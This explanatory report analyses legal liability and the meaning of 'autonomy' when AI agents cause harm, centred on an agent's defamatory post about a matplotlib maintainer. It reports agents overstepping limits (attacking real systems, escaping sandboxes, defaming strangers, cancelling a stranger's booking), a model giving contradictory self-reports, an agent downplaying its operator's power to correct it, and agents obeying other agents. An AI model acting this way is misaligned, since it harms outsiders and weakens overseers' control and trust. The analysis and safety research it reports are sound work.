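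Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its target, which a public blog post easily does. Identifying the publisher is harder. An agent isn't a legal person, so the claimant has to show that a human or a company published the statement. American law recognises negligent as well as intentional publication, so an operator who carelessly gave an agent a blog might count as the publisher.

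Schneier (2026) explains in *AI and Liability* that a phone company traditionally isn't liable for what callers say, while a newspaper is liable for what it chooses to print. In June 2026 a German court treated Google more like a newspaper when it held the company liable for its AI search summaries, which the court called "above all an expression of Google's business activities". An operator who tells an agent to blog has also chosen to have it publish. But a hobbyist's posts aren't an expression of business activities, and American courts don't have to follow a German ruling.

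The lack of an order matters most for fault. A private person who sues usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher didn't take reasonable care to check whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Somebody who orders a smear may well know that it is false. An operator who never read the post could hardly have known, so a politician might lose a case that a volunteer maintainer would win as a private person.

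*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) uses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google as an example of a "sensational" way to prove actual malice, in which a chatbot allegedly "rats out" its maker. The chatbot's statements alone would be weak evidence. In July, Google lost its attempt to have the case thrown out (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling requires Google to defend the suit but doesn't establish that it defamed Starbuck.

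Whether a statement caused harm, like whether it is false, doesn't depend on whether anyone ordered it. American courts can presume harm from some kinds of accusation, including many about a person's fitness for their profession. But when the subject is a matter of public concern, the Supreme Court allows presumed damages only if the claimant proves actual malice. A dispute about whether software projects should accept code from AI is probably a matter of public concern. Without proof of actual malice, Shambaugh would then need evidence of actual injury, and the damage to him seems to have been limited.

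### Ordering, configuring, supervising and stopping

An operator can contribute to an attack in several ways, and each is difficult to prove for a different reason.

| What the operator did | Argument for liability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the attack | The operator used the agent to publish it | Proving that there was an order |
| Gave the agent a combative character | This created a foreseeable risk | Showing that false accusations were foreseeable, and not just rudeness |
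| Let the agent publish without review | The operator failed to take reasonable care | Deciding how much care a hobbyist owes to strangers |
| Left the agent running after learning of the attack | The operator knew of the problem and could have stopped it | Showing what the operator knew, and what harm followed |

Kolt draws on the American law of agency, under which a person can be liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" someone who acts on their behalf. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doesn't argue that the existing law applies directly to software. Choosing a model and writing its personality file would resemble selecting and training an employee, and leaving the agent switched on after an attack would resemble retaining a bad one.

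The principal is liable only for foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. In February 2026, an operator could fairly say that no agent was known to have attacked a stranger without being told to. That excuse became much weaker once the matplotlib case was in the news. Using the same personality file might therefore have been negligent by December, even if it was only unwise in January.

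Another part of agency law could reward carelessness. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has, so Kolt warns that operators could try to avoid liability by exercising less of it. The matplotlib operator's habit of telling the agent not to ask would then count in the operator's favour. A rule against negligent supervision avoids this problem because it makes the operator liable for failing to control the agent.

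The argument for liability is simplest once the operator knows about the attack. Agency law also makes principals liable for acts they ratify, or adopt afterwards, though leaving a post online may not amount to adopting it. American courts have sometimes held property owners responsible for refusing to remove defamatory graffiti, but it is unclear how far that principle extends to websites. Keene's amended complaint makes a similar argument, alleging that Google kept publishing false claims long after he had complained. A judge had already let part of his case proceed in September.

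The matplotlib operator left the agent running for six days. But the operator says the agent had reported negative feedback, which isn't the same as a warning that the post contained false statements. A claimant would need to show that the operator had read the post or received a specific complaint.

### A worked example in tort law

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and uses the matplotlib attack as one of four worked cases. Under this proposal, a court would examine the records to find where the agent departed from the task its operator had authorised, rather than ask what the agent intended.

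Yao divides the attack into three stages:

1. The operator authorised a broad task of coding and blogging.
2. The agent turned criticism of its work into a personal attack.
3. The agent published the attack without human review.

Yao classifies the first stage as ordinary delegation, in which a person sets the aim and the agent chooses the means. The second is closer to "autonomous drift", in which the agent substitutes an aim of its own. For Yao, the problem at the third stage is again the means, because publishing the post could have legal consequences and the agent should have asked first.

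In another of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao compares an agent delegated a task like this to an independent contractor. A client generally isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so Yao would look first to the company that built or deployed an agent able to make such commitments unchecked. Yao compares an agent that drifts to an employee who abandons the job to pursue private business. The employer is then no longer liable for the employee's acts, and by analogy Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

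To tell delegation from drift, a court would ask whether the logs show that the agent chose the harmful act as a means to the operator's aim. The matplotlib attack could be either. Shaming a maintainer is a way to get code accepted, but the agent also planned to gather evidence for "AI contributor rights", which, as far as anyone knows, the operator hadn't asked for.

Both comparisons shift liability from the user towards the developer. That makes sense for a company selling a finished product, but less so for OpenClaw, because its users choose the model, edit the instructions and decide what the agent may publish. Yao partly allows for this by placing more of the liability on an operator who deliberately gave the agent broad freedom or ignored signs of trouble. The main liability could still fall on a developer or deployer whose system could publish damaging claims without specific permissions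 or review. An OpenClaw operator is usually the deployer too, and so could be liable in both roles. Yao doesn't say what share of the damages each party should pay.

Yao expects messy evidence, which a court might have to piece together from configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, the operator's prompts, publication times, and records of which model was running. If the logs are missing, Yao would let the court draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled them, or make that party prove its case. This would help when nobody admits giving an order, because an operator would no longer benefit from losing the transcript.

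American federal courts are more cautious. A judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party intended to deprive the other side of them. The operator of the agent in the matplotlib case was reportedly deleting the agent's machines in February. But Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down, so the operator would have an innocent explanation for the deletion.

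Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Before any act that is irreversible, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders, the software would have to describe what it was about to do and get a person's approval. It would also have to keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. OpenClaw's default instruction to ask first probably wouldn't meet this standard, because Yao wants the software itself to enforce the check. An operator who knowingly switched the checks off would bear more of the fault, but Yao doesn't think general permission to send replies should cover false accusations. Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking through approvals.

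### The argument that nobody can answer for the harm

Yao is confident that existing law can find the responsible parties if the records are good enough. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible.

Researchers analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals, which they had collected for a broader project. They identified 20 conditions that prevent accountability and turned each into a question. One question is whether a specific person is accountable for bad outcomes, and another is whether human oversight can keep up with the system.

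They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, the software has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaims liability. They found no evidence of the other three, which were people deferring too readily to the AI, people claiming that it is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

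OpenClaw meets 17 of the 20 conditions, but some of them apply to any AI system, even a carefully supervised agent with a named owner. No AI system is a legal person or can experience punishment, for example. The total therefore isn't a measure of how unaccountable OpenClaw is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system, and that it was unusually autonomous.

Some of their answers are also debatable. They describe the matplotlib agent as having a "human-passing" identity, but Shambaugh closed its pull request because its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. They also count the speed of the attack as evidence that no human could have intervened in time, but a simple approval step would have made the agent wait.

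Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agent was at first the only party anyone could identify. But the operator had set up the agent and could have switched it off, so a responsible person existed and simply hadn't been identified. Their discussion supports this distinction. They class most of the conditions as neither fixable with existing measures nor impossible to fix. Their examples of impossible accountability involve holding the AI itself to account, and for those they suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting where the systems can operate. This is a good argument against blaming the agent, but it doesn't show that no human could be held accountable.

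In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician Adam Schiavi warns that legal personhood for agents would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they set in motion. He proposes that every agent have a publicly named "human-of-record", who authorises what the agent may do and remains answerable even if it exceeds those limits.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

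One person Nguyen and colleagues interviewed pointed out that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly compares running an agent to walking a dog off the lead. The comparison fits the matplotlib case because an owner who lets a dog run free is relying on its training, and is responsible if that turns out to be a mistake. But a dog's owner is usually close by, while an agent's owner could be anywhere.

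Kolt argues that duties need enforcement, and that the usual penalties don't work on an agent because by default it values neither money nor freedom. Enforcement therefore has to reach a person, which requires tracing the agent to its owner. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". His own case is weak evidence that it is effective, since the attack didn't change matplotlib's decision, but he is right that it is hard to trace.

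In the United States, a claimant can try to identify an anonymous speaker by suing an unnamed defendant and asking the court to order a website to hand over account details, though many courts first require some evidence that the claim is sound. GitHub's terms have long required a human to accept responsibility for an automated account and provide an email address. That address might lead to the operator, unless they took care to use one that couldn't be traced to them.

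Other proposals would make tracing routine. Kolt discusses identifiers that show when an agent is involved, logs of what it does, and a registration system like the one for businesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that workshop participants warned of a "traceability crisis" and called for "responsibility anchors", which are identity markers and audit records that stay with an agent as it moves between systems. An identifier has to lead to the agent's owner to be useful. A label reading "AI agent" would have added little in the matplotlib case, because everybody already knew that MJ Rathbun was one.

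A public register of agents and their owners would expose anyone who used an agent to contribute to open-source software under a pseudonym. Many people contribute under pseudonyms, and some have good reasons, such as a hostile government or a stalker. The register could instead keep the names private and release them only on a court's order, but it would be an attractive target for hackers. Moltbook's security breach in its first week shows how easily a new service can lose control of its data.

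People who run free software on their own machines could also ignore the register. Websites might respond by asking every user to prove that they are human, which would inconvenience people who have never used an agent. Kolt cites a proposal for "personhood credentials", meant to let people prove this without revealing who they are. Such credentials could help keep undeclared agents out, but by design the victim of an attack couldn't use them to find out whom to sue.

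### Statutes and bills

Yao reports that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that it acted autonomously. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

Other areas of American law have larger gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts alone. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. This is less of a problem in defamation law because a private person suing usually needs to prove only negligence.

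The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. In October, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing. This was apparently the Philadelphia homicide tip in the AI Incident Database. If so, Anthropic itself operated the agent, which makes responsibility much easier to assign than in the matplotlib case.

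In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose making developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. That wouldn't help the target of a defamatory post. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would apply product liability law to AI systems, including claims over defective design and failure to warn.

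The case for liability without fault depends on how much harm careful people can prevent. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. If a well-configured agent still defames someone, a negligence rule leaves the victim to bear the loss. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop favoured deciding in advance who is liable for each stage of an agent's life, so that every party could take precautions and price the risk. Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the matplotlib case these might be different parties, since the operator could most easily have prevented the attack, while a model company could more easily pay.

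In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about existing safeguards. They argue that agents are software that engineers can restrict through training and APIs, the interfaces by which programs send requests to other services. An API can effectively stop an agent from making purchases its owner hasn't authorised. It is less useful against defamation, because a blogging service can check whether an account may post, but can't easily check whether the post is true.

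### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects have set rules on AI faster than legislatures have. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 policies on AI contributions from popular projects and well-known organisations. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, and 15% forbade it. These rules are very new; in a separate set of 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 dated from 2026.

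Twenty-six of the 281 policies, or about 9%, explicitly disallow autonomous agents. Several name OpenClaw. The python-attrs policy, for example, reads "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw". The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for agents to remove the project from their list of targets, which works only if the agent reads and obeys it.

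The 9% figure understates how many projects exclude unsupervised agents. Two thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and an agent working alone can't meet that requirement. And 43% make the human contributor accountable for the submission. A few projects welcome agents, and at least one has lifted its ban on AI-generated pull requests.

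A project can close a pull request or ban an account, but it can't compensate a maintainer whose reputation an agent has damaged. A ban doesn't necessarily prevent attacks either, since the matplotlib agent attacked Shambaugh after he enforced such a rule. The testing tool Vitest has a policy that at least prompts the owner to come forward. Its maintainers label pull requests that seem entirely automated, and these close after three days unless a real person responds.

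## Why published analyses disagree about autonomy

Two people can agree on everything Ingrid did with her bird-records agent and still disagree about whether she directed its attack on Pavel. Suppose both accept that she wrote a combative personality file, gave no order about Pavel and was asleep when the post went up. One says the agent acted on its own, while the other says it was following her instructions because she set it up to behave like this. No transcript could settle this, because they disagree only about what "direct" means.

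If one of them thought Ingrid had messaged the agent at midnight telling it to attack, and the other thought she hadn't, they would disagree about a fact, and they could check the agent's logs to see who was right. Published arguments about autonomous agents often mix the two kinds of dispute.

### Whether a task or a character is an order

Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests. In the worst of those incidents, Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company, and nobody told it to publish a malicious package or to use a leaked password to get into a real security company's database. After the disclosure, the neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do" (Ahmed, *‘Going rogue’*, 2026), which is wrong about that incident if taken literally.

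Anthropic later tested how well the model kept to an explicit limit. Researchers restarted it close to its harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. In the runs where it continued, the model wasn't doing exactly what people had told it to do.

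A better argument is that operators are responsible for what their agents do, whether or not they ordered it. Daniel Feenberg, who compared AI to a typewriter in a comment on Schneier's blog, wrote that "the human agent is responsible and should bear the blame". On The Shamblog, a reader called Criticas compared the matplotlib operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it. The gun comparison is more accurate, because the gun's owner is at fault even though nobody told the monkey to fire. But if "directed" covered every act that an operator's set-up made possible, no agent could ever act undirected, and we would need a new word to distinguish ordering an attack from failing to notice one.

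A personality file can still be specific enough to count as an order. A reasonable test is whether the agent could have followed the instruction without doing the harm. "Don't stand down" isn't an order to attack under this test, because an agent could follow it by politely asking the maintainers to reconsider. "Publish an attack on anyone who rejects your code" is one, even if the operator wrote it before anyone had rejected anything.

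Agents can also take orders from other agents. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. METR thinks agents may have treated such messages as instructions. One of the AI tools METR used to read the transcripts suggested that a malicious submission was less worrying because the other agents had approved it. No person ordered these acts, so they were undirected in the sense used here, but an individual agent may only have been following another agent's instructions.

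### Agents that people told to hack

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says of the British government test, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She connects the incident to reward hacking, in which a system technically achieves its goal through a shortcut that violates its designers' intent. Her explanation therefore doesn't imply that anybody wanted the agent to invent a German engineer.

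The hacking task is evidently not the whole explanation, because some agents with other kinds of work also try to cross boundaries. Anthropic gave its models simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and IT operations, and counted how often they tried to get out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to work in. Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 never. However, the models couldn't finish these jobs from inside the sandbox, so the results fit a broader version of Mitchell's point, that an agent that can't reach its goal by permitted means will often try others. Trying to leave a sandbox is also very different from deceiving or defaming somebody.

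The matplotlib attack is harder to explain this way. The agent's task was to fix bugs in scientific software, and when one project turned it down, it could have moved on to another. The explanation fits the Australian gym agent much better, since that agent cancelled a stranger's reservation after its owner asked to move up the waiting list.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport blames the agents' design. He argues that language models produce text that is plausible but doesn't reliably follow human norms, so a program that automatically carries out their plans is bound to behave erratically. He compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, and calls it "spectacularly negligent" to leave such a system running unwatched for days.

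Newport is right that an agent can do harm without a hidden agenda, but the agents' behaviour was more consistent than "erratic" suggests. Mythos 5's bad arguments about whether its target was real all favoured continuing the attack, and about 700 OpenAI agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face. If a developer can predict such tendencies in its agents, the case that it was negligent gets stronger.

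Newport also points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has never gone rogue. This is weak evidence that its design is safer, because AlphaFold has no email account or command line it could use to attack anyone.

### What "rogue" hides

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures "a multitude of important issues". Mitchell worries that it obscures the human decisions behind an incident. Ahmed thinks this suits the technology companies, because people seem less responsible if the public believes that agents are autonomous. He cites the researcher Kate Crawford, who uses "accountability laundering" for arrangements in which the designer, the deployer, the business client and the user can all say they don't yet know who is responsible.

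The strength of this objection depends on what "rogue" means. The word is wrong for the British test if it means that an agent pursued its own agenda, since AISI says the agent acted to complete its assigned task. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. The word is accurate in both cases if it means that an agent went beyond what its operator had authorised. It is badly misleading if it implies that no human was at fault.

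Calling a model's behaviour autonomous can hide the developer's part in it, as Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 shows. The company made two versions and trained one partly on exercises about respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The other version didn't get these exercises, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

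The label also covers different kinds of failure. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, that Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and that the British institute did so on purpose. Techdirt avoids the label but still lists the British test among three incidents in which agents evaded their sandboxes, although the institute found that none of its agents had tried to break out.

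### A tendency across developers

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems. He is struck by how often agents chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful. He tells Scientific American that the behaviour may be hard to eliminate, and not a quirk of one company's training, because models from several developers showed it. He says the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it and still can't, but that the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

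This claim is about a tendency, so evidence can count for or against it. Similar behaviour at several companies gives it some support, but the results aren't independent, because the companies train their models in similar ways and most of the incidents happened in similar hacking tests. METR reports that about 30% to 40% of the targets in the benchmark OpenAI was using were impossible to break into by the permitted route, which would push any persistent model towards cheating.

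Training can also change the tendency a lot. When Anthropic continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more of the boundary exercises, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The released model scored 4.1. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. "Stubborn" still seems fair, because Anthropic's newer models did something severely harmful in about a third of runs of the company's own hacking test.

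Mitchell, Moody and Hobbhahn can all be right. A company can train a model that tends to cross boundaries, a tester can give that model a hacking task and an open connection, and a journalist can describe the result with a word that hides both decisions. All three can also be right if an operator is responsible for whatever character or task they set.

The analyses conflict when they treat either the task or the model's tendency as the whole explanation. Neither can be, because different models given the British institute's 100 simulated challenges tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in anywhere from 0% to 60% of runs, and a "DO NOT ATTACK" notice stopped most of Mythos 5's simulated attacks.

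### Whether the answer matters to victims

Scott Shambaugh thinks people worry too much about whether anyone ordered the attack on him. He argues on The Shamblog that the news is bad either way, because if somebody did, a tool now makes targeted harassment easy and untraceable, and if nobody did, software is choosing to attack people who get in its way. In a later post, he writes that the precise degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but "doesn't change what this means for the rest of us".

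He is right that a false accusation does the same immediate harm whoever thought of it. He also argues that if an agent can drift into attacking somebody, a person could easily make one do so deliberately. That is sound, but the reverse inference is not, because an attack that somebody ordered is almost no evidence about whether agents attack people unasked.

What a victim should do next depends on whether a person directed the attack. Shambaugh worried less about his physical safety because a machine had written the post, but if the operator ordered it out of anger, a hostile person was behind it. Another victim, who comments on The Shamblog as Miss Kitty, says she had to delete a social media page because a stalker had programmed 300 bots to harass her. Shutting down an agent may end the problem if it attacked unprompted, but a stalker can start another one.

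Courts need the answer too, because an order is strong evidence of fault, even though an operator can be liable without one.

Developers need this distinction because directed and undirected attacks call for different defences. When somebody directs an attack, the request may reveal it. Anthropic found that its filters for hacking requests would have triggered almost at once in its three main incidents, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Such filters would detect nothing in a request to fix bugs in scientific software. To stop an undirected attack, a developer has to check what the agent does, which can be harder. Anthropic's tool for checking individual actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, but only 7% of an unreleased model's actions in another.

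Forecasters need to distinguish directed from undirected attacks because the two would grow for different reasons. Suppose people order 900 attacks in a year and agents launch another 100 without being asked. The following year there are twice as many malicious operators and ten times as many agents. If directed attacks rise in proportion to operators and undirected attacks in proportion to agents, there will be 1,800 directed attacks and 1,000 undirected ones. A forecaster who assumed that people ordered all of the first year's attacks would have predicted 2,000 attacks instead of 2,800.

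### Why the records fall short

Disputes about the facts can be hard to settle because the people who know them often have reasons to hide or distort them. An operator who ordered an attack has an obvious motive to deny it, but operators can also gain from exaggerating an agent's independence. Shambaugh suggests that the excitement around OpenClaw might have tempted the matplotlib agent's operator to do so. Companies can protect a model's reputation for safety by blaming a faulty test, but Newport thinks it is also "good business to keep us scared instead of angry".

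Agents' own accounts are not reliable evidence of their autonomy. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun could have switched it off, but in a comment quoted on The Shamblog, the agent argued that its operator could do little to correct it beyond adding a note to its prompt.

Anthropic studied the problem more systematically by pausing the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when promised that its answer would stay private. When it did, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%. Its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed.

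Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These gave weak signs that what Mythos 5 wrote didn't always match its internal state, but the tools' output is sometimes made up. The company's researchers disagreed at times about what it means for a model to hold a belief, so the seemingly factual question of whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote depended partly on definitions.

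The written reasoning that investigators rely on can change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When the software condensed the transcript at one point, Mythos 5 went from almost never acknowledging that it might be causing real harm to acknowledging it about 40% of the time.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested also complicates the analysis. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after writing that the environment was fake. Because it was fake, researchers can't easily tell whether the models had guessed correctly or were making an excuse.

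Other records are lost or never kept. For example, nobody may have saved the earlier versions of an agent's personality file. Strangers can also destroy records. In an experiment described by TechCentral.ie, an impersonator opened a new private channel with an agent, which trusted the displayed name and deleted its own configuration files, memory and records. For agents used in business, public information often doesn't show whether anyone monitors a record of each agent's actions, according to a study quoted in beSpacific's *MIT*.

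When good transcripts exist, the developer or tester usually controls them. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack was unusually open, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the review's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

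The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI tools to read most of them. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. OpenAI also limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, so METR had to paraphrase others.

### Records that could settle a case

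According to The Decoder, METR says that outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to do a thorough investigation. At OpenAI, METR got many transcripts and interviews, but it couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

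A single transcript can mislead readers about how an agent usually behaves. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, which looks like good judgement. When researchers reran the episode, the model kept attacking most of the time. Equally, an agent that attacks somebody once might do so only once in a thousand tries.

| Record | What it could distinguish | What it could not distinguish |
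|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and messages | An order from an unprompted act, and an operator's instruction from one by a stranger or another agent | A broad instruction from an order, if people disagree about what counts as one, or a genuine log from a skilfully altered one |
| Dated history of the personality file | A file that was combative from the start from one that became so gradually | The agent's own idea from an edit that the operator asked for, unless the prompts survive too |
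| Exact model version | An attack typical of that model from one that is out of character, if others have tested it | An ordered attack from an undirected one |
| Repeated reruns | A regular result of the set-up from a fluke, and the effect of the personality file from the effect of the model | What happened in the original session, or ordinary behaviour from behaviour that changed because the model suspected a test |
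| Operator's identity | Somebody with a grudge or a financial motive from somebody with neither | A person who gave the order from one who was only careless |
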